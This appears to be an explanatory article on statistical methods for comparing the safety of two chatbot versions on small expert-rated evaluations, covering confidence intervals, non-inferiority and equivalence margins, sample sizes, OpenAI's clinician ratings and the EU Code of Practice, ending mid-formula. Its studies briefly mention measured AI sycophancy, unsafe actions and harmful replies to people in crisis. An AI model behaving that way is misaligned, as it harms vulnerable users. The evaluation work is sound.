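# Comparing the safety of two model versions on small expert-rated evaluations

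## What two versions are compared on, and what the comparison can show

Developers of AI chatbots often replace the underlying language model, and each time someone has to judge whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In a common kind of evaluation, the developer or an outside auditor gives both versions the same test inputs and counts how often each responds harmfully. A computer program can identify some kinds of harmful response, but evaluators ask psychiatrists or other specialists to judge others, such as harmful answers to a person who is thinking about suicide. Specialists' time is scarce, so expert-rated evaluations tend to be small, sometimes only a few dozen inputs. With so few inputs, one version can score better than the other by chance.

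A version's unsafe rate is the share of its responses that the experts judge unsafe. The difference is the new version's unsafe rate minus the old version's, in percentage points, so a negative number favours the new version. For example, if the old version is unsafe 20% of the time and the new one 12%, the difference is −8 points. Calculating the difference is easier than determining how far it would hold for other inputs, responses and experts.

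### From scenarios to verdicts

Evaluators usually start from a scenario, such as a user who has stopped taking an antipsychotic drug and now believes the neighbours are watching the flat. From one scenario they may write several prompts to give the models, which might include one that states the belief outright and another that only hints at it. Each version produces a response to each prompt, and an expert rates the response. Often several experts rate the same response, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their ratings into a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

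For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), researchers wrote 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 matched control prompts without it. They gave all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT, which produced 474 responses. Two main raters scored every response (948 ratings), a third scored 170, and the researchers added a consensus score for each response. The public data file therefore has 1,592 rows, but the study used only 79 psychotic prompts. Responses were scored from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate). To combine the ratings, the researchers took the median of the two main ratings and rounded down, so when the raters were one step apart, the response got the milder score.

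Other expert-rated sets also collect many scores from few prompts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each scored 360 responses to 90 prompts on eight factors, producing 8,640 scores. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), two raters each made 448 yes-or-no judgements on responses to 16 prompts. Extra scores on a response help to settle whether that response was safe, but they give no information about how the model would handle a prompt outside the set.

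Cost limits the number of prompts, because each one can require many expert judgements. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) collected 5,600 physician scores on two models from 40 medical cases, or 140 scores a case. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a rough idea of the price, though its 20 clinicians wrote scoring guides for medical cases rather than rating responses. They spent 919 hours on 3,108 guides, which is nearly 18 minutes a guide, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. If a rating took as long, 360 ratings would cost about $10,600. The developer also has to pay for new ratings of every new version, because it writes new responses that the old ratings don't cover.

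An automated judge, a language model that rates responses in place of a person, costs far less than expert raters but can miss failures they catch. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 142 outputs that physicians had scored as failures, along with the correct diagnoses, and it passed 47.9% of the outputs.

### The prompts as a sample

Suppose the new version gets fewer unsafe verdicts than the old one on a set of 60 prompts. That is a fact about those verdicts and needs no statistics. It is uncertain whether the new version would do better if it answered the same prompts again, because a model can respond differently each time, or whether it would do better on other prompts of the same kind.

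*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy across all similar questions. Estimates of the broader accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test while the evidence that they differ across all similar questions remains weak.

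Most people who read a safety comparison want to know how the models would behave on prompts beyond the ones tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) handles this by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions. Expert-written prompts aren't literally drawn that way, so the population is best read as the prompts that the same experts might equally well have written. If they set out to write hard prompts, it is a population of hard prompts, and its unsafe rates will not match those in ordinary use.

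Four statistical terms describe the uncertainty, and they need careful definitions because even trained people misread them. A review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants found persistent misreadings in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*).

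If a version is unsafe on 18 of 60 prompts, its unsafe rate is 30%. Another 60 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the usual estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/60), or 5.9 percentage points.

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from about 18% to 42%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, and the assumptions behind the calculation held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. The textbook interval is also unreliable for an evaluation this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it is usually much too narrow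 with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends other methods for small sets.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis being tested, usually that the two versions are equally safe, and all the other assumptions of the analysis are true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3. The first has a standard error of 2 and a p-value of 0.13, and the second has a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.003. By convention, people call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so only the second trial would qualify, although both found the same difference. A p-value of 0.13 does not mean there is a 13% chance that the versions are equally safe, because the calculation assumes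 that they are.

Power is calculated when planning an evaluation. It is the probability that the planned analysis will support the claim if a stated true difference holds. In a worked example by Miller, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions for 80% power to detect a true difference of 3 points. With 60 questions and the same assumptions, the power would be about 11%, so the evaluation would miss a real 3-point improvement roughly nine times in ten.

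### Four possible outcomes

A comparison can end in more ways than "safer" and "not safer". Which claims the data support depends on where the confidence interval for the difference lies, and on the margin, the largest worsening that the evaluators will accept, which they fix before they see any data. With a margin of 5 points, the outcomes look like this:

| Confidence interval for the difference (points) | Outcome | Reason |
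|---|---|---|
| −20 to −4 | Safer (superiority) | The whole interval is below zero |
| −9 to +3 | No worse (non-inferiority) | A worsening of 5 points or more is outside the interval |
| −4 to +3 | Equivalent | The whole interval lies between −5 and +5 |
| −14 to +8 | Undecided | The interval includes a large improvement and an unacceptable worsening |

The claims can overlap. An interval from −4 to −1 supports both "safer" and "equivalent", because the new version is better by less than the margin. An interval wholly above zero would mean the new version is less safe. Small evaluations often end in the bottom row, which people misreport more often than any other because "we found no significant difference" sounds like "there is no difference". An interval from −14 to +8 is compatible with no difference, but also with a change in either direction that would matter a great deal.

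### OpenAI's clinician ratings of October 2025

A real comparison of this kind appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the new model with earlier ones, among them GPT-4o. OpenAI reported fewer "undesired" responses in all three areas:

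| Area | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | n |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 507 |

Clinicians reached the same conclusion about a response 71–77% of the time. The evaluation is large for an expert-rated one, and its three results all point in the same direction. They probably reflect a real improvement, but readers can't work out from the post how large or how certain it is.

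Each percentage is a relative fall, and the main gap is that OpenAI did not publish the clinician-rated rates before and after it. If GPT-4o gave undesired responses in 50% of the mental health conversations, a 39% fall takes the rate to 30.5%, a difference of −19.5 points. If it did so in 10%, the rate falls to 6.1%, a difference of −3.9 points. OpenAI also published no confidence intervals, which depend on the baseline rate too. If the 677 are independent responses split evenly between the two models, the textbook 95% interval for the difference runs from about −27 to −12 points in the first case and from about −8 to just above zero in the second. The same 39% fall could therefore be a clear improvement or an inconclusive result. OpenAI chose the conversations to be likely to provoke bad responses, so the higher baseline is the better guess.

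It is also unclear what n counts. The three figures add up to 1,814, which fits "more than 1,800" responses, so n is probably the number of responses from all the models together. We still don't know how many prompts there were, how many scenarios they came from, or whether every model answered the same prompts. The figure 677 is prime, so it cannot be the number of prompts multiplied by the number of models. If n does count responses, then either some prompts lacked a rated response from one of the models, or the models were given different prompts. Shared prompts allow a more precise comparison, because a prompt that is hard for one version is often hard for the other, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

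The comparison also depends on how the prompts were chosen. If testers kept a prompt because GPT-4o had failed on it, some of the fall would appear even if the new model were no safer overall, because different models fail on different prompts. Raters disagreed on about a quarter of responses, so a reader would also want to know whether each response had one rating or several, and if several, how OpenAI combined them into one verdict.

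OpenAI's companion document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), does not fill these gaps. It contains no clinician ratings. Its scores come from automated judges and compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, omitting GPT-4o. On the mental health set, the share of responses that the judges found not unsafe rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. But the addendum gives no sample sizes for the safety sets and no intervals, and OpenAI built those sets around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The 65-point rise therefore cannot replace the missing clinician baseline.

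OpenAI's later reporting has the same gaps. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". That could mean a relative increase of 50%, such as from 60% to 90%, or an increase of 50 percentage points, such as from 40% to 90%. The post has no baseline rates, sample sizes or uncertainty intervals for that figure.

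For each version of ChatGPT, the academic study *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of an inappropriate response to a psychotic prompt divided by the odds for a control prompt. The ratio was 9.08 for GPT-5 (95% interval 4.24 to 21.02) and 14.15 for GPT-4o (95% interval 6.12 to 37.23). Both intervals are entirely above 1, so both versions clearly did worse on psychotic prompts, but the intervals are wide, so the study's 158 prompts give only a rough estimate of how much worse.

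### An invented dataset

The following invented evaluation gives every count, so that readers can see what difference each piece of information makes when it is missing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot responds more safely than the old one to people in distress. Its clinicians devise 20 scenarios and write three prompts for each. Both versions answer every prompt once. Three experts rate each response as safe or unsafe, and the majority decides.

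| Level | Count |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 20 |
| Prompts (3 per scenario) | 60 |
| Responses (1 per prompt from each version) | 120 |
| Ratings (3 per response) | 360 |
| Verdicts (1 per response) | 120 |

The old version gets an unsafe verdict on 18 prompts and the new version on 9. Because both answered the same prompts, the verdicts can go side by side:

| | New version unsafe | New version safe | Total |
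|---|---|---|---|
| Old version unsafe | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Old version safe | 3 | 39 | 42 |
| Total | 9 | 51 | 60 |

The two versions got the same verdict on 45 prompts, with both unsafe on 6 and both safe on 39. On the other 15, called discordant prompts, one version was unsafe and the other safe. Only discordant prompts affect the difference between the two versions' unsafe rates. The new version was the safe one on 12 of them and the old version on 3.

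The discordant prompts are not spread evenly over the scenarios:

| Scenario | Prompts with only the old version unsafe | Prompts with only the new version unsafe | Net change in unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| F | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| H | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| J to T (11 scenarios) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
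| Total | 12 | 3 | −9 |

Ten of the twelve prompts on which the new version did better come from four scenarios. Prompts from the same scenario tend to get similar verdicts, so those ten may give less information than ten unrelated prompts would.

The old version's unsafe rate is 18/60, or 30%, and the new version's is 9/60, or 15%, a raw difference of −15 percentage points. The discordant prompts alone give the same difference, since (3 − 12)/60 = −0.15. A press release in the style of OpenAI's post could describe this result as 50% fewer unsafe responses (n=120).

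## Choosing the claim and the margin before the ratings are collected

A developer who announces "50% fewer unsafe responses" is claiming superiority, but developers often need to show something weaker. Many updates aim to make a chatbot cheaper or better at some other task, and for those it may be enough to show that the new version is no less safe than the old one. A developer who has compressed a model to run on cheaper hardware may want to show that its safety has hardly changed in either direction. These claims need different tests, and all except superiority need a margin. Evaluators should write down the claim and the margin before the experts rate any responses, because it is easy to find a claim that fits the results once they are in.

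### Hypotheses for the three claims

A statistical test compares a null hypothesis with an alternative hypothesis, which is the claim the evaluators want to make. They keep the null hypothesis unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. If they reject it, they accept the alternative. In the table, *d* is the true difference between the versions' unsafe rates across all prompts of the kind tested, and *m* is the margin.

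| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | The data support the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *d* ≥ 0 | *d* < 0 | the 95% interval ends below 0 |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≥ *m* | *d* < *m* | the 95% interval ends below *m* |
| Equivalence | *d* ≤ −*m* or *d* ≥ *m* | −*m* < *d* < *m* | the 90% interval lies between −*m* and *m* |

Many textbooks state the null hypothesis for superiority as *d* = 0 and test for a difference in either direction, but this doesn't change how to read the 95% interval.

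The null hypothesis for non-inferiority is that the new version is unacceptably worse, so the developer has to produce evidence that it isn't. If the evaluation has too few prompts, the confidence interval is wide and the developer usually can't claim non-inferiority. An ordinary test for a difference creates the opposite incentive. With too few prompts, it usually shows no significant difference, and a developer who treats that as proof of safety benefits from testing less. Non-inferiority tests are still vulnerable to noisy ratings, because random rating errors make two versions look more alike than they are.

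### Two one-sided tests

Evaluators test the two parts of the null hypothesis for equivalence separately. One test checks whether the data are incompatible with the new version being worse by the margin or more, and the other whether they are incompatible with its being better by the margin or more. If both tests reject, evaluators conclude that the difference lies between the two limits. This procedure is usually called two one-sided tests (TOST). Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, set it out in 1987 for comparing drug formulations, and Daniël Lakens later popularised it in psychology.

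Suppose a large evaluation finds a difference of +1 point with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the margin is 5 points. The estimate is 4 points below the upper limit of +5, which is 4/2.2 or 1.82 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is 0.035. It is 6 points above the lower limit of −5, which is 2.73 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.003. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the versions are equivalent at the 5% level. The p-value to report is the larger one, 0.035.

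A one-sided test at 5% rejects when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors inside the limit. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, fits between the limits. Here the interval runs from −2.6 to +4.6. Using a 90% interval instead of a 95% one still keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5%. The true difference can be beyond only one of the limits, and the test for that limit wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.

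The European drug regulator, the EMA, recommends testing non-inferiority with a two-sided 95% interval or a one-sided 97.5% interval, which give the same upper limit. Either gives a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug that is worse by the full margin. An ordinary two-sided 5% test has the same chance of declaring a drug better when it is no better, so a single interval can be used to test both non-inferiority and superiority.

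Under the two conventions, the same data can show equivalence but not non-inferiority, because the non-inferiority standard is stricter. In the example, the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to +5.3, so the new version is equivalent to the old at the 5% level but not non-inferior at the 2.5% level. A developer could choose whichever convention gives the more favorable result, so the plan should state the confidence level as well as the margin.

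An evaluator can also run the procedure in reverse and report the smallest margin the data would support. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this after asking language models whether someone had altered their internal computations. In more than 11,000 paired trials, the models' answers were almost exactly as good as guessing. With so many trials, even a trivial departure from guessing could be statistically significant, so Ferrara instead reported an upper bound on the models' ability, which was 0.15 percentage points above chance on the study's measure. In the example above, the smallest margin would be 4.6 points. This number is useful to publish, but it can't replace a margin chosen in advance, because someone who has already seen the result would still have to decide whether a worsening of 4.6 points is acceptable.

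### How large a margin

Medical trials have used margins for decades. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises drug companies on non-inferiority trials, which they usually run when they can't use a design such as a comparison with placebo. The ICH, through which drug regulators agree common rules, defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable inferiority and says that researchers select it before the trial (quoted in stat-wiki's *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Trial Design*). The EMA says that researchers must justify a margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and that no single rule covers every clinical situation. Regulators apply the idea to harms as well as benefits. For example, a newer EMA draft guideline includes "non-inferiority of risk profiles" in its scope.

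For a chatbot, the margin should depend mostly on the severity of the harm. A developer might tolerate a few more responses that are cold or omit a helpline, but it should not tolerate a few more that describe a method of suicide. It makes more sense to count the gravest failures separately and let a single one block the release than to choose a margin for them. Even then, a small evaluation offers limited reassurance. If none of 60 independent prompts produces such a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

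The old version's unsafe rate matters too, because a fixed number of points can be a small change or a very large one. The last column of this table shows a relative margin, under which the unsafe rate may rise by up to a sixth of its old value:

| Old version's unsafe rate | Rate at a 5-point margin | Increase over the old rate | Rate at a one-sixth relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 17% | 35% |
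| 10% | 15% | 50% | 11.7% |
| 2% | 7% | 250% | 2.3% |

At a baseline unsafe rate of 30%, a 5-point margin is the same as a relative margin of one-sixth. At 2%, a 5-point margin would allow the unsafe rate to more than triple, which is hard to describe as "no worse". But a 5-point rise means 500 more unsafe responses in every 10,000 conversations of that kind whatever the baseline, and the number of people affected is a good reason to use an absolute margin. A relative margin protects a low rate better, but at 2% it allows a rise of only a third of a point, which no evaluation with a few dozen prompts could detect. A small expert-rated set may therefore be unable to support any non-inferiority claim worth making about rare failures.

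A margin in percentage points also depends on a forecast of how often the old version is unsafe. If the developer expects it to be unsafe on 30% of prompts and the experts find 10%, a 5-point margin that looked modest allows a 50% relative increase. The plan should state the expected baseline so that readers can see whether the margin still makes sense.

A method from drug trials can also be used to set the margin. According to MedDeviceGuide, a trade publication, researchers first make a conservative estimate of how much the existing treatment improves on placebo. They then decide how much of that benefit they are willing to lose, typically keeping at least 50% to 75%. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a placebo would be the same chatbot before its developer trained it to handle people in crisis.

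In the invented evaluation, the margin is 5 points. Suppose earlier testing had put the old version's unsafe rate on prompts like these at about 30%, and crisis training had lowered it by at least 20 points. A loss of just under 5 points would leave at least three quarters of that gain. Five points is three more unsafe verdicts on 60 prompts. Because the clinicians wrote difficult prompts, a 5-point difference here may not match the difference in ordinary conversations with distressed users. The developer also treats any response that encourages suicide as a reason to stop the release, whatever the overall difference. A stricter reader could reasonably ask for a margin of 3 points. Calculation can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much harm to accept in exchange for the update's other benefits.

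That reasoning did not depend on the number of prompts. Sixty prompts will often be too few to show non-inferiority with a 5-point margin. In that case, it is better to collect more prompts, or to acknowledge beforehand that the evaluation will probably be inconclusive, than to widen the margin to 10 or 15 points so that 60 prompts are enough.

### Losses that add up over several releases

A margin limits the loss in one comparison, but losses can add up if a developer compares each release only with the one before. With a 5-point margin, five releases could each stay within the margin by being almost 5 points worse than the last, and together raise the unsafe rate from 30% to nearly 55%. MedDeviceGuide calls the same problem in successive medical devices "biocreep".

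A version that is worse by the full 5 points has a 2.5% chance of passing, so five such losses in a row are very unlikely. Smaller losses are the more realistic danger. The next table is for a case where every release is truly 2 points worse than the last and each evaluation is large enough to give a standard error of 1 point.

| Release | True unsafe rate | Chance of passing against the previous release | Chance of passing against the original |
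|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | – | – |
| 1 | 32% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 34% | 85% | 17% |
| 3 | 36% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 38% | 85% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 40% | 85% | below 0.1% |

If the developer compares each release with the previous one, there is about a 45% chance that all five pass, even though the unsafe rate rises by 10 points in total. Larger evaluations don't help, because each 2-point loss is within the margin. The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version. If that version is the original, the second release would probably fail, and the third almost certainly would.

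To use a fixed reference, the developer has to keep the old model running and have experts rate its responses again alongside the new ones, since a different panel, or the same panel a year later, may judge more strictly. When a release proves safer, it should become the new reference to protect the improvement. If the new version in the invented evaluation really has halved the unsafe rate to 15%, and the developer keeps the old version as its reference, a later release could have an unsafe rate above 30% and still pass.

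### Changing the claim after seeing the results

A developer that planned to show non-inferiority may also claim superiority if the 95% interval lies entirely below zero. It doesn't need to correct for testing twice, because any interval that ends below zero also ends below the margin, which makes superiority a harder test attempted only after passing the easier one. If the new version is truly worse by the margin or more, a false claim of either kind requires an error in the non-inferiority test, which has at most a 2.5% chance. If it is worse by less than the margin, non-inferiority is true and only the superiority test can be wrong, again with at most a 2.5% chance.

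A developer that fails to show superiority can claim non-inferiority instead only if its plan already set the margin. Suppose the interval runs from −14 to +8, so superiority has not been shown. If the developer could choose a margin now, it could declare that anything less than 10 points worse is acceptable and claim non-inferiority from the same data. It could always find a margin large enough to do this. A developer that may want non-inferiority as a fallback should therefore set a margin in the plan, even when it expects the new version to be clearly safer.

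### An effect that was both significant and equivalent

An interval can also lie entirely between zero and the margin, which means the new version is worse, but by an acceptable amount. In its guidance on medical technologies, the consultancy YHEC (2021) describes such a result as statistically inferior, but not to a clinically significant degree.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a clear example. The study compared ways of deploying a model rather than versions of it, but the statistical question was the same. It tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and then through three scaffolds, meaning software that wraps a model in extra steps:

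- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools.
- A multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer.
- Map-reduce, which splits the task into parts and combines the answers.

Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 points before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 scored responses.

Gringras found that the share of unsafe responses rose by 0.8 points with ReAct. The 95% interval was 0.2 to 1.2 points and the p-value was 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the effect was statistically significant. The 90% interval, 0.30 to 1.19 points, was well inside the margin, so the effect was also equivalent to zero for the study's purposes. The multi-agent scaffold gave nearly the same result. Map-reduce raised the unsafe share by 7.3 points, far beyond the margin.

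Gringras calls the ReAct effect, one more unsafe response in every 133, "practically negligible". That is probably fair for wrong answers to trivia questions, which this benchmark mix partly measures, but it might not be for dangerous advice to people in crisis. The effect also stopped being statistically significant when the analysis left out either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro. The estimate shrank to about half a percentage point in both cases, so the evidence that the average effect is small looks stronger than the evidence that it is real.

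The average concealed larger changes in individual models. These are the changes in each model's unsafe share, so a positive number is a worsening:

| Model | ReAct (points) | Multi-agent (points) | Map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.8 | +3.9 | +6.9 |
| Llama 4 | −2.4 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +2.8 | +3.9 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +15.5 |
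| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.3 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| All six | +0.8 | +0.8 | +7.3 |

With ReAct, the scores of four of the six models changed by 2 points or more, with three getting worse and one improving. The most extreme case was sycophancy under map-reduce, where the average hardly changed even though the rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the 2-point margin. A developer that pools several kinds of harm into one unsafe rate can hide a worsening in the same way, so the plan should list the categories that must each meet the margin.

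Scoring was automated, with no human experts. A program extracted the answers to multiple-choice questions, which made up 80.7% of the total, and a language model judged the remaining 19.3%. Part of Gemini's apparent loss under ReAct came from answers that the program could not read. But automation also made the 2-point margin feasible. At the earlier estimate of $29.50 per rating for clinicians' time, having an expert rate each response once would have cost about $1.8 million.

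Other researchers have chosen different margins. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used 3 points to test whether a method of speeding up models affected their safety. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a margin of 10 points in advance for the gap between models' accuracy on English and Korean puzzles. The observed gaps ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, which counts as equivalence with a 10-point margin but could not with a 2-point margin. Readers therefore need to know the margin to interpret a claim of equivalence.

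Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, chose a margin after seeing their main results. They had compared two variants of a technique for changing how often models take unsafe actions, and had concluded that their tests showed neither a difference nor equivalence. A reviewer then suggested a margin of 7 points, and all five comparisons fell within it. Their original analysis used wider intervals to allow for 18 comparisons, and one of these, from −7.01 to +3.15, would have extended 0.01 points beyond the margin. Bonás and colleagues label the 7-point analysis exploratory and write that nobody had specified the margin in advance or established that 7 points is negligible. That is the right way to report such a margin, but their claim is still much weaker than the one Gringras could make.

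### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a comparison for the most advanced AI models that resembles non-inferiority. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company can skip independent external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

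Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for that status. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. It must not know of any difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. And the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Lower scores are better because the chapter mostly concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

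Like a non-inferiority test, this approach checks for harm in one direction and tolerates a small amount of it. But it gives no figure for the tolerated amount and no confidence level, and it doesn't require companies to set either in advance. The phrase "margin of error" is also confusing, because it usually means the uncertainty of a measurement, whereas a non-inferiority margin is the worsening that people are prepared to accept. Suppose a new model scores 4 points higher than the reference on a test of dangerous skills, with an interval from −8 to +16. A company could argue that the increase is within the margin of error and that the model passes. With a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, the model would fail because the interval extends well above 5.

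Another sentence in Appendix 2.2 favours the stricter reading. It requires companies to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". Uncertainty should therefore make the status harder to obtain, as in a non-inferiority test. A company could satisfy both passages by naming the largest acceptable increase beforehand and requiring the whole interval to lie below it. The Code permits this but doesn't require it, so the condition is closer to the principle of non-inferiority than to an actual test.

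The Code deals better with accumulating losses. Under Appendix 2.1, a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment and had its risks judged acceptable. On a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled a reference therefore can't become the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

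The glossary says that companies may demonstrate an evaluation's "internal validity", meaning that its results are accurate and free of methodological flaws, with methods such as using "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power. For evaluations with human raters, the glossary suggests blinding the raters or reporting how far they agree. These are examples, not requirements, and the glossary doesn't say how large a sample is large enough. The Code also may not cover an evaluation like the invented one. Its four specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which don't include chatbot responses to people in crisis, although public mental health is on a longer list that companies must consider when identifying other risks.

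## How many prompts, responses and raters are needed

Once a developer has chosen a claim and a margin, it can estimate how many prompts the evaluation needs. The number depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect and how often the two versions get different verdicts on the same prompt. It is better to make this estimate before the experts start work, because expert-rated sets often need more prompts than the budget allows.

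### Prompts needed to show superiority

Each prompt gets a score of −1 if only the old version is unsafe on it, +1 if only the new version is, and 0 if both get the same verdict. The average score is *d*, the new version's unsafe rate minus the old version's. The squared score is 1 for a discordant prompt and 0 for any other, so its average is *q*, the share of discordant prompts. The variance of the scores is therefore *q* − *d*², which Wang (2025) also derives in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If the versions are equally safe, *d* is 0 and the variance is *q*.

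The evaluators will claim superiority if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors below zero. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because an estimate lands less than 0.84 standard errors above the truth 80% of the time. Solving for the number of independent prompts gives:

*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*²

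Suppose the developer expects 25% of prompts to be discordant and wants to detect a true fall of 15 percentage points. The first term is 1.96 × √0.25, or 0.98, and the second is 0.84 × √0.2275, or 0.40. Squaring their sum gives 1.91, and dividing that by 0.15² gives about 85 prompts. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the number rises to 113.

The invented evaluation has 60 prompts. If they were independent, it would have about 65% power to detect a halving of the unsafe rate. But the prompts come in groups of three that share a scenario. If the design effect is 2, the 60 prompts provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and power falls to about 37%, so the evaluation would miss a real halving more often than not. Reaching 80% power at that design effect would take 170 prompts.

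The number of prompts rises steeply as the difference gets smaller:

| Discordant share | True difference of 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68 | 155 | 626 |
| 25% | 85 | 194 | 783 |
| 30% | 103 | 234 | 940 |

The invented evaluation later finds exactly 25% discordant prompts and a 15-point fall. The developer has to choose both figures beforehand, and real plans are seldom so accurate. The difference should be the smallest one that would matter, not the one the developer hopes for. The discordant share can come from a pilot or an earlier release. Without either, a rule of thumb from Wang may help. On tests with right and wrong answers, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy. An unsafe rate of 30% would give 0.21, close to the 0.2275 above, but a developer who uses the rule for expert verdicts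 should also try some higher values.

Fewer prompts are needed when both versions answer the same ones. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% would take 85 shared prompts, but about 121 per version, or 242 in all, if each version had its own. Standard sample-size calculators often assume separate samples. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used one to plan its study and got 796 observations per condition for a difference between 50% and 57%. The paper treated that figure as a rough benchmark because its design reused the same prompts. A paired comparison with 25% discordant prompts would need about 400 prompts.

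### Prompts needed to show non-inferiority

For non-inferiority, what matters is the distance between the true difference and the margin, *m*:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / (*m* − *d*)²

With 15% of prompts discordant, the numbers are:

| True difference | Prompts for a 5-point margin | Prompts for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points safer | 116 | 52 |
| No difference | 471 | 118 |
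| 2 points less safe | 1,305 | 184 |

If the two versions are equally safe, 60 independent prompts give a 17% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 5-point margin, and about a 52% chance with a 10-point margin. A developer that expects its update to leave safety unchanged therefore needs a much larger evaluation than one that expects a big improvement. Showing equivalence takes slightly more prompts than showing non-inferiority, because the estimate has to be clearly within both an upper and a lower limit. With a 5-point margin and no true difference, it takes about 514 prompts at the 5% significance level.

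When failures are rare, the margin must be small, and a margin one third the size needs nine times as many prompts. If each version is unsafe on 2% of prompts, their safety ratings can differ on at most 4%. A 1-point margin could then take about 3,100 prompts, and a margin of a third of a point about 28,000, which is more than any panel of psychiatrists will rate.

### Miller's general formula

Miller gives a formula that also works for graded scores and for several responses per prompt:

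*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²ₐ/*K*ₐ + *σ*²ᵦ/*K*ᵦ) / *δ*²

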